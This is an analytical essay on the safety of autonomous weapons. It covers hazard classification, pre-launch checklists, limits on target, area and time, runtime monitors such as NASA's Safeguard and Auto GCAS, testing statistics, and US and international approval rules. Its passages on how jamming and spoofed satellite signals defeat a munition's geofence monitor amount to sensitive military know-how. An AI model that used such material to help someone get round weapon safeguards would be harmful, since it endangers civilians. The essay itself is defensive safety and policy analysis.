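| Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | A drone that needs an operator's approval and has separate locks on its warhead |
| Influential | Supplies safety information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | A map of usual lorry traffic |
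| No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety information | A program that orders spare parts |

These names do not match the Pentagon's terms for weapons. The Pentagon classifies a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous, but the missile's guidance software could belong in the Autonomous category because nobody can intervene after launch.

The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. If a failure could kill someone, the first two categories require analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. The third requires all of this except the code analysis. If a unit loads software that lets a drone attack without approval, the drone may move from the third category to the first, possibly without anyone having analysed its code. Until someone does, the programme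 has to record the software's contribution to the risk as High.

Code review reveals less about a neural network than about ordinary software, because the network's outputs depend mostly on its weights. An analyst could confirm that the code is correct and still not know whether the network confuses logs with rocket tubes, so testing has to provide most of the evidence.

### Questions to ask before a launch

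A brigade about to launch a munition has no time for a full analysis, but its staff can work through a checklist. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a Center for Naval Analyses study sponsored by the US Navy, provides one. Stumborg and colleagues extracted 4,641 items from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine and papers by opponents of autonomous weapons. Removing duplicates and items outside the study's scope left 565 questions in 13 groups. A user can answer most of the questions with yes or no.

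Several groups of questions bear directly on tasking. One concerns whether a mission's length and area invalidate the risk assessment staff made beforehand. Others cover protected people and objects, the adequacy of testing, and loss of control over the system. Stumborg and colleagues intended the questions both for engineers writing requirements and for commanders, who could use them as a pilot uses a pre-flight checklist.

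Going through the full list at 30 seconds a question would take almost five hours, so commanders have to choose the questions that fit their operation. Stumborg and colleagues did not rank the questions, because importance depends on the situation. They point out that frequency in the literature is a poor guide to a concern's importance, since only two of their documents mentioned whether a system could recognise a surrender. Their reason is fair, but without a ranking, an officer short of time has to decide which questions to skip.

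The list may also leave out ordinary tasking errors, because Stumborg and colleagues deleted concerns that autonomy did not introduce, such as mistyped coordinates and stale data. A brigade would be wise to add its own questions about such errors.

Some failures arise when people and software pass information to each other. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find these failures during design. Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. They check each point against a general list of failures, adapted to the job, and trace the causes and effects through the diagram.

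One set of questions covers whether the person is using the software as its designer intended. Another covers how accurate the machine's output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, how the machine reports uncertainty, and how it performs at the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

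The paper's worked example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends a landing order for aircraft. If controllers cannot understand its recommendations, they might ignore them all, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or follow them anyway, which they call misuse. The same risks would apply to software that suggests search boxes to the brigade's staff. An officer who accepts a suggested box without knowing that the software ignores civilian traffic is misusing it, much as some Patriot crews placed too much trust in their system's classifications.

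The question about the designer's intention is a simple test for improvised use. If the answer is no, the earlier analysis may not apply. The question about the edge of the design conditions is harder to answer, and Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not be able to detect when it has reached that edge. They illustrate the method but do not test whether analysts who use it find more failures than analysts who don't.

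### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will occasionally fail however well people analyse them. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. He wrote the book after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

Perrow's argument depends on two features of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to think. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of small faults, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts and interactions.

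The cancelled search for the lorries shows how this can happen. Designers add a cancellation command to protect civilians, and a crash site where the cancelled munition can come down. When refugees happen to stop at the site, the two precautions together cause their deaths. The STPA table includes this case because an analyst thought of it, but Perrow argues that a complicated system has many more combinations than anyone can list.

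Scharre applies Perrow's argument to autonomous weapons and concludes that better design, testing and training can reduce accidents but cannot eliminate them. This is partly because any fixed risk above zero accumulates with repeated use. If a harmful combination occurs on average once in 10,000 flights, the chance of at least one occurrence in 10,000 flights is 63 per cent. Perrow's more controversial claim is that organisations cannot push the risk low enough, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires that people be free to investigate unexpected problems, but tight coupling requires drilled, centralised responses because events move quickly.

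Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree with Perrow. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that ran a nuclear power station. These organisations had few serious accidents despite dangerous and complicated work. Their staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported mistakes. They also switched between styles of management, which Perrow had thought very difficult. A carrier normally has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor on the flight deck can halt a landing if he sees a danger.

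The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that someone did stop them and that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The disagreement is partly about whether that record is due to good organisation or luck.

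For autonomous weapons, the high-reliability argument is strongest when a trained unit repeats a familiar task and learns the result each time. An aircraft carrier's crew handles many landings and sees the result of each within seconds. Perrow's pessimism seems better justified for a brigade that sends munitions over a jammed front, because the brigade may never learn what they hit and, if the task is improvised, has no earlier attempts to learn from.

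## Limits built into the task and the weapon

A limit can reduce the harm from an error that no analysis predicted. For example, a munition with one warhead can make only one wrongful attack, whatever error caused it. Designers build some limits into the weapon, and staff enter others with the task.

American designers have long restricted autonomous weapons to a library of approved targets, a search area and a search time. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes this practice in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, published in 2021 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. One such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended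 engagements was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

### What each limit stops

Developers limit the type of target by choosing which target profiles go into the library. Lookalikes and decoys defeat this limit. If staff drew the search box over a school by mistake, a library containing only rocket launchers would probably protect the building, but not an allied launcher of the same model. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that the limit is more dependable for objects that are military by nature, such as warships. A bridge, by contrast, may stop being a lawful target during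 the search if soldiers stop using it.

Staff set an area limit by entering the corners of a box, and software checks the weapon's position against the box. False satellite signals can defeat this check. The limit stops a weapon from straying, and a smaller box contains fewer lookalikes, which is why the chance of a wrongful attack was 25 per cent in the 25-square-kilometre box and 63 per cent in the larger one. But a boundary around the wrong place gives no protection, as the mistyped grid reference shows. An exclusion zone has the same weakness, because a 300-metre radius around the wrong position for the village may cover an empty field. A higher headquarters could load a second, larger boundary from its own records. The munition would then reject a box outside the brigade's sector, but it would still accept one over the wrong valley inside the sector.

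A time limit usually starts at launch, but the information behind the task was gathered earlier. Suppose a drone photographs the ridge at 10:00 and staff consider the picture good for an hour. A munition that takes off at 10:50 with a 40-minute limit could still attack at 11:30, half an hour after the picture expired. Staff can avoid this by setting the limit as a time of day. When the time runs out, the weapon deactivates itself, which may mean ending the search, self-destructing or flying to a chosen place. The limit fails if the clock is faulty or if the situation on the ground changes sooner than staff expected. It reduces the danger to a refugee column that arrives late, but it does not protect against a record that was wrong before launch, as in Minab.

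The area also has to be larger when the target has more time to move. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. A ship at 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so after a half-hour flight the missile would have had to search about 700 square nautical miles. Halving the flight time would have cut that to about 180.

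The most reliable way to limit the number of attacks is to load fewer warheads, because a software counter can fail or be changed. A unit can still defeat this limit by launching more weapons with the same task. A single weapon can also carry many warheads. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40, each of which selects and attacks an armoured vehicle. Limiting the number of attacks does not prevent the first wrongful one, but it gives people a chance to discover a bad target description before the second. A brigade with 20 munitions gets that chance only if it launches one and examines the result before launching the rest.

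Forces, rather than the weapon's software, keep civilians out of an area. They can declare an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and on land they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings. This fails if civilians don't hear the warning or have nowhere else to go. Where it works, it protects against a target description that is too broad, because the area contains no civilian objects that could match it, such as lorries carrying drainpipes. It does not help if the munition searches an area that forces haven't cleared. The CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, had nearly ideal surroundings because it sat in deep water with no civilian objects nearby. It ignored surface ships and released its torpedo only when it detected a hostile submarine. Allied crews would have known where the mines were.

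A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator must confirm each target. The weapon sends her a picture, and its warhead stays locked until she approves. Jamming can therefore prevent every attack, and confirmation gives no protection if the operator approves everything. Boulanin and colleagues consider a weapon with such an operator to be autonomous in effect. Like supervision, confirmation can save the forestry truck but probably not the allied launcher. It also requires many people. The study cites a formula from research on robot crews that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (the equipment a vehicle carries) and a safety officer, so twenty munitions with one payload each would need 41 people.

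### How strict the match should be

The table shows how many more targets the weapon misses, and how many fewer wrongful attacks it makes, with a stricter confidence threshold. It applies the earlier search formula to the 25-square-kilometre box, with two lorries per square kilometre and invented recognition rates.

| Threshold | Launchers recognised | Lorries mistaken for launchers | Launcher attacked | Wrongful attack | Nothing attacked |
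|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 4% | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 1% | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.2% | 57% | 7% | 36% |
| 99% | 30% | 0.05% | 30% | 2% | 68% |

The 60 per cent threshold produces fewer successes and more wrongful attacks than the 80 per cent threshold, because the munition often uses its only warhead on a lorry before it reaches the launcher. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the success rate by 6 percentage points and the rate of wrongful attacks by 18, a trade most commanders would probably accept. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the success rate by 27 points and the rate of wrongful attacks by only 5.

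### A monitor that can overrule the controller

Limits on area, time and number are simple enough for a small, separate program to enforce. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a complex primary controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks its commands. If a command would break a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose complex flight controller runs alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

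The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. No brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore calculates whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits if it took over now. If it could, the primary controller's command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over.

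NASA's Safeguard, a separate unit for small drones, applies this idea to boundaries. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *Safeguard*, describe how it continually estimates ε, the farthest the drone could travel after an emergency shutdown. It compares ε with the drone's distance from the boundary, using a safety factor ρ, which is greater than 1:

- farther away than ρ × ε: the flight continues
- between ρ × ε and ε: Safeguard warns the autopilot or pilot, who can still turn the drone away
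- closer than ε: Safeguard cuts the motors or releases a parachute

If the brigade's munition is 500 metres up and flying at 50 metres a second when its motor stops, it will take about ten seconds to fall and travel about 500 metres in that time, ignoring air resistance and gliding. The shutdown therefore comes 500 metres from the boundary, and the warning comes at 750 metres, using a safety factor of 1.5. At twice the speed, both distances double.

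The shutdown signal goes to a mechanism separate from the autopilot, because the autopilot may have failed. The NASA team verified the boundary calculations by mathematical proof, which is much harder for a large neural network. Updating the primary controller does not require repeating this verification, which is an advantage for weapons whose software changes often.

The US Air Force has a well-tested monitor in its F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor called on him for the third time to recover, the system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft came out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*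 credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. The laboratory, as a developer of the system, estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Engineers have also had to reduce needless interventions, partly by adjusting the altitude margins, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

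A monitor can also learn when to intervene. In a flight simulator, the learned rule in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did consistently better than one that engineers had written. But a learned rule is harder to check, and monitors are attractive mainly because people can check them.

Runtime assurance works only for limits that the monitor can measure, such as position, time and the number of attacks. To tell whether a lorry is civilian, the monitor would need its own recogniser, with all the testing that requires. The monitor would also enforce a wrong boundary as strictly as a correct one. Young and colleagues consider boundaries the most error-prone data that operators load, and borrow aviation standards that require a record of every change. Such a record would help investigators find out who entered a wrong corner of a boundary, though perhaps only after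 the attack.

### What is safe for an armed drone

For an F-16 about to hit the ground, pulling up is almost always the safe choice. An armed drone has no equivalent.

| Action | When it helps | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | The drone has enough fuel and a reliable position | It carries a live warhead over friendly troops and may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Loiter | An operator can decide within minutes | It may run out of fuel over a village |
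| Disarm and land | The warhead has a dependable lock | Children or enemy soldiers may find the explosive |
| Crash at a chosen site | The drone cannot get home | People may have moved to the site |

A sensible design would combine these actions. According to NASA, Safeguard first prompts a civilian drone to stop and find another route, then to make an emergency landing, and cuts the power only as a last resort. A munition could disarm first, loiter while the operator decides, and leave for its crash site while it still has enough fuel to get there. With 60 minutes of fuel and a site ten minutes away, it would have to leave by minute 50.

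The munition should also stay disarmed after a breach. If it re-armed as soon as it drifted back into its box, it would resume the search with whatever fault had caused the breach. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a backup controller that keeps control until a specified condition is met, for example so that a person can investigate strange behaviour.

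In the last moments of an attack, no safe action remains. For example, a munition that dives at 50 metres a second and needs three seconds to pull out must start pulling out at least 150 metres from the target.

### Jamming and false satellite signals

A location limit depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the munition has to rely on motion sensors, whose errors add up. Suppose the error can grow by five metres a second. After 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes, it could reach 2.5 kilometres, the distance from the centre of the brigade's box to its nearest edge. After that, the munition could be outside the box even when it estimates that it is at the centre, so it should stop searching.

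False signals are more dangerous because the receiver keeps reporting a plausible position. If an enemy shifts that position by one metre a second, it will be 2.4 kilometres off after 40 minutes. Comparing it with the motion sensors would not reveal the shift, because their own error can grow faster than that. The monitor would still show the munition inside its box after it had drifted out.

Young and colleagues say a monitor needs better position data than the drone it watches. Their prototype has a second positioning system that uses small transmitters on the ground, which a brigade may be unable to place near a ridge the enemy holds. A single warhead still limits the munition without satellites, and so does a time limit if the munition has its own clock. Boulanin and colleagues similarly recommend relying more on target limits and fail-safe mechanisms where an enemy may jam the link to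 the operator.

### Refusing a task outside the tested conditions

Planning software could compare each new task with the weapon's test record and block any task that does not match. The record would have to list the terrain, weather, light, viewing angles, target models, enemy countermeasures and software version in each trial, and the number of trials and errors. The planning software would also need current information about the search area. If a condition there is unknown, such as whether there is snow on a ridge, the software should treat it as untested.

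The test record has to cover combinations of conditions. Trials in summer woods and on snowy fields do not show how well the recogniser works in snowy woods. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and three viewing angles make 72 combinations. Testing each one 100 times would take 7,200 flights, so the record will have gaps and the software will refuse many tasks.

Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when a system nears the edge of its design conditions, or a safety margin around the conditions in which people expect to use it. They say that confirming where the edge lies is an open research problem. An in-flight check for unfamiliar images could catch some conditions that the record leaves out. But neither check would catch the mistyped digit, because the next valley has the same trees and weather.

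A commander may have good reasons to override a refusal. Rockets may be killing her soldiers, and she may know that the snow melted this morning. She is also responsible for the attack. If she cannot override the check, her unit may install software that lacks it, leaving no record of the decision. According to Defence Blog, Auto GCAS has a pilot override even though its purpose is to save the pilot.

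However, a commander who overrides the system mostly risks the lives of people near the target, whereas an F-16 pilot who does so mostly risks his own. Having the authority to override also doesn't mean she knows how often the recogniser fails in snow. Overrides may become routine, especially if the software rejects tasks too often. Commanders are also most likely to use them when they have the least time to think.

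The best compromise is probably to let the commander override the limits when conditions are untested, but not when the search box covers friendly troops or a hospital. In those cases, staff should correct the task or the map. For an override, the commander would have to give a reason and accept a smaller box, a shorter search or a required confirmation. Testers should receive the results so that they can add them to the record.

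### Two proposals and what became of them

SIPRI and the Red Cross wanted their study to inform limits that states could agree on. Work wrote his seven principles mainly for American forces, although he hoped they would also lead to international norms. Under his principles, a responsible human chain of command must direct every use of a weapon. Only people may decide to start an attack that could kill, and they cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon needs enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians. Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may complete it within authorised limits and without further oversight. Work thinks this satisfies the requirement for human judgement, so supervision is "discretionary, not mandatory". Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is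 not behaving as expected, and must order an investigation into any unintended engagement against noncombatants.

| Issue | SIPRI and the Red Cross, 2020 | Work, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time | Strict limits, especially for weapons that move or search for a long time | Limits that the chain of command authorises |
| Civilians | Keep them out of the area or add other controls | Operators must know whether they are present |
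| Supervision | Necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings | Depends on the weapon and the situation |
| People as targets | Supervision or remote control is probably always necessary | No separate rule |

Work uses the CBU-105 to defend his position on supervision. Its 40 warheads attack within seconds of release, so checking each one would take 40 operators. He adds that a general supervision requirement could drive commanders back to unguided weapons, which may cause more collateral damage. His argument is convincing for an attack that ends in seconds, on a group of vehicles that someone has just selected, but much less so for a 40-minute search, when the situation can change and an operator has time to notice. The SIPRI and Red Cross position is better for that kind of task, as long as the link works.

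Work's requirement for sufficient information may do the most to prevent tasking errors, because an officer who must know who is in the assigned area has to check it. But his rule on investigations is too narrow, because it would not cover an attack on an allied battery.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which Work quotes, required a weapon to keep its attacks within the time its commander intended. The 2023 version added a limit on geographical area and other constraints. The directive still does not require a supervisor for every autonomous weapon, as Work recommended, but the Pentagon does not seem to have formally adopted his seven principles.

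No binding international limits have followed. Government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but the November 2026 review conference in Geneva only extended the work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Limits on target, area and time predate both proposals, and forces already use exclusion zones or barriers around some mines and air defences. Recent practice in Ukraine has sometimes been less careful. For example, Russian operators sent a drone into Zaporizhzhia with apparently no way to call it back.

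## Testing, approval and the rules on who may accept the risk

Limits on a task protect people only if the weapon behaves as expected within those limits. Armed forces run trials to check that it does, and officials use the results to decide where units may use the weapon and against which targets. A unit that improvises uses the weapon in a way that nobody has tested or approved.

### What a clean series of trials can prove

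Suppose testers fly the brigade's munition past 300 lorries and it attacks none of them. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 passes without an attack would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make it even less likely. Testers therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent.

For n independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate p comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly

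p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Any failure raises the bound. With one failure it is about 4.7/n, so testers need about 475 trials to support a rate of 1 per cent. The munition that identified its targets correctly in 95 of 100 trials could have a true error rate of about 10 per cent.

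Even an error rate of 1 per cent per lorry gave the commander's 25-square-kilometre task a 25 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. That chance would fall to 1 per cent only if the munition attacked no more than about one lorry in 3,000, and testers would need 9,000 clean passes to support a claim that it met this rate.

The formula assumes independent trials, but passes on the same day share light, weather and often lorries. Suppose testers make 30 passes on each of ten days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always identical. With a standard correction, the 300 passes count as about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 to nearly 4 per cent. If there were no failures, testers can't estimate the correlation from the results, so they have to take it from other trials or guess.

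The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 285 of the 300 passes took place in summer and 15 in snow, the overall bound is still 1 per cent, but a brigade fighting in snow needs the bound for snow alone, which is 18 per cent.

After a software update, engineers can replay thousands of recorded images through the new version overnight and compare the two versions' outputs. This is a good way to catch new mistakes on old scenes, but the recordings won't include a decoy that the enemy introduced last week. Simulation has the same limitation. It can provide 30,000 flights at low cost, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulator, so live trials still have to show that the simulator predicts real failures.

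Developers can also mislead themselves by repeating a trial until it goes well. If the true error rate is 1 per cent and they run five series of 300 passes, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one series will show no errors. Anyone who approves a weapon should therefore ask for the results of every series.

A trial in which staff enter the correct task shows nothing about tasking errors. Testers could plant errors in some exercises, such as wrong grid references, old maps and missing exclusion zones, and count how many the staff catch. The same formula gives the bound for those checks.

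### Drone boats that failed in trials

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a US Navy test off California in which a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat rammed it and jumped over its deck. The boats were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea, though he survived. A person familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

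In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had stopped in the water during another exercise off California that May. Sailors warned that people could die if the problems continued. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing.

Anduril has a point, since a trial that never produces a failure may be too easy. But these incidents show why testing a vehicle and its software separately is not enough, though they provide no evidence about recognition errors because none involved a boat choosing a target. The ramming also shows that stopping works as a fail-safe only if nearby boats detect that the boat has stopped.

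### What the American directive requires

In the United States, trial results feed into a process established by the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets no maximum failure rate. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions, and for a standard of testing that reflects how bad an unintended engagement could be. One senior official is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Leaving the failure rate open is defensible, because an anti-ship missile over the open ocean and a drone over a town need different limits. But officials could then accept 300 failure-free trials or demand 30,000, and either choice might satisfy the directive.

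The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's state and make clear how to switch functions on and off. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly.

Most new autonomous weapons then need two approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the plan with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American officer. They check, among other things, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. Before units receive the weapon, the same group checks the results,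 with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research and engineering. The group must also confirm that a monitoring regime will detect changes in the surroundings, the data and how units use the weapon.

The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
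- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against such objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

The exemption for base defence is reasonable where there is no time to choose each target. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption benefits people inside a defended base at some risk to the crews of passing aircraft.

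In urgent cases, any of the senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause covers the senior review and its criteria. It doesn't mention the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, so those seem to remain. The clause also sets no expiry date, which is a weakness because the weapon may still be in use long after the emergency.

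Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Critics and defenders sometimes misread it as either a ban or unlimited permission. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) makes a distinction which helps in understanding the directive. It separates direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust the machine's performance. The paper also quotes American diplomats who argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement. That is a fair criticism of nominal supervision, but the case for indirect control then depends heavily on the trials.

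### When the weapon or its use changes

An approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. For the brigade's munition, the rules seem to work like this:

| Change | What the directive seems to require |
|---|---|
| The programme office adds lorries to the target library | A new senior review if the difference is substantial |
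| The office adapts the munition for snowbound forest | The same |
| Engineers retrain the recogniser | New tests, and a new review if the algorithm differs substantially |
| A brigade sends the unchanged munition into snow | No automatic review, but commanders must stay within the testing and approval |
| A brigade makes the search box four times as large | Unclear, unless the approval specified a maximum area |

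The most worrying gap is that the list of changes that require a new review omits area and search time, even though the larger box more than doubled the chance of a wrongful attack. Officials could close this gap by writing a maximum area and duration into each approval.

Combatant commanders, who run American forces in a region such as the Middle East, must ensure that their forces use weapons only as tested and approved. They must also ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption. A crew with a semi-autonomous missile would break this rule by sending it to find any tank of a certain model without the senior approval. The directive has no quick procedure for a brigade that wants to improvise at short notice, so the brigade may have to choose between obeying, seeking a waiver that arrives too late, and going ahead without one.

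### Pressure to approve weapons faster

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive and requires a review every year. The update's publication is still unconfirmed, so any changes it makes are unknown.

The memorandum orders officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. The rule of three can support a claim of reliability, but robustness is much harder to show because testers cannot sample conditions they have not thought of. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and those methods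 could matter more to a brigade than the wording of the directive.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since tried to speed up approval of anti-drone weapons. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

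Much of this is sensible. Delay can also kill people, a second review of identical evidence adds little, and time-limited approval is better than a permanent waiver. The danger is in the words "same use", because an error with the same jammer or interceptor could do far more harm at an airport surrounded by houses than over the desert range where it was tested. Officials may also find it easier to approve a doubtful request than to defend a refusal in writing. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reissued the memorandum in November.

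Independent testers have also lost capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. Under the directive, that office sets standards for realistic trials. On 30 September 2026 he gave the office for unmanned systems a central role in autonomy. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the unmanned systems office can influence testing priorities, funding and purchases, and is to try out a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. An office under pressure to field weapons quickly has a reason to favour trials that the weapons will pass, so someone outside it should choose the trial conditions.

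Software rules have become more careful. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance that took effect on 8 September requires a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software. Teams must also record the models, versions and main datasets they used to generate or test software. Without this record, nobody can tell which trials apply to the version a unit has loaded.

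### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the US military approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to the doctrine, people currently start actions, but in future systems AI is expected to start them while people monitor. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and enemy advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

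This is a forecast in a chapter on the future. It doesn't authorise any weapon, and the directive's reviews still apply. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. The statement is about AI, so it may not cover older automatic defences such as the Patriot.

Other parts of the doctrine are more cautious, warning against relying too much on AI without human oversight and adding material on reducing harm to civilians. The doctrine also suggests using AI to compare information from several sources. Some targeting experts hope that software could check targets against public maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine, which might have caught the record behind the Minab strike. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they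 use, but they cannot exercise that responsibility well without figures on how the tool performs in their area.

### Legal reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state decides how to conduct the review, and only a minority of the treaty's members are known to do so systematically. The United States is not a member, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews when its armed forces buy or modify one.

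A legal reviewer asks whether the weapon is banned outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends on trial data. If testers have measured the munition only in summer on open ground, the reviewer can reasonably approve it only for those conditions. A review before purchase can't decide whether a particular attack would be proportionate, because that depends partly on which civilians are near the target at the time.

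It is less clear whether a new use of an old weapon needs a new review. The phrase "method of warfare" suggests that it can, since a method is a way of using weapons. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews also covers modified weapons, so a drone that gains target-selection software should count. But states did not expect reviewers to foresee every possible misuse, and one officer's decision hardly amounts to a state adopting a method. A single improvised flight probably does not trigger Article 36, but an army that tells all its brigades to copy the flight has probably adopted a new method.

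Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum calls for lawyers to finish legal reviews within about ten days of receiving the information they need. That may be enough time to review a familiar jammer, but a ten-day review would be too slow for a recogniser that engineers retrain every week. In that case, the lawyer would do better to specify in advance which changes require another review.

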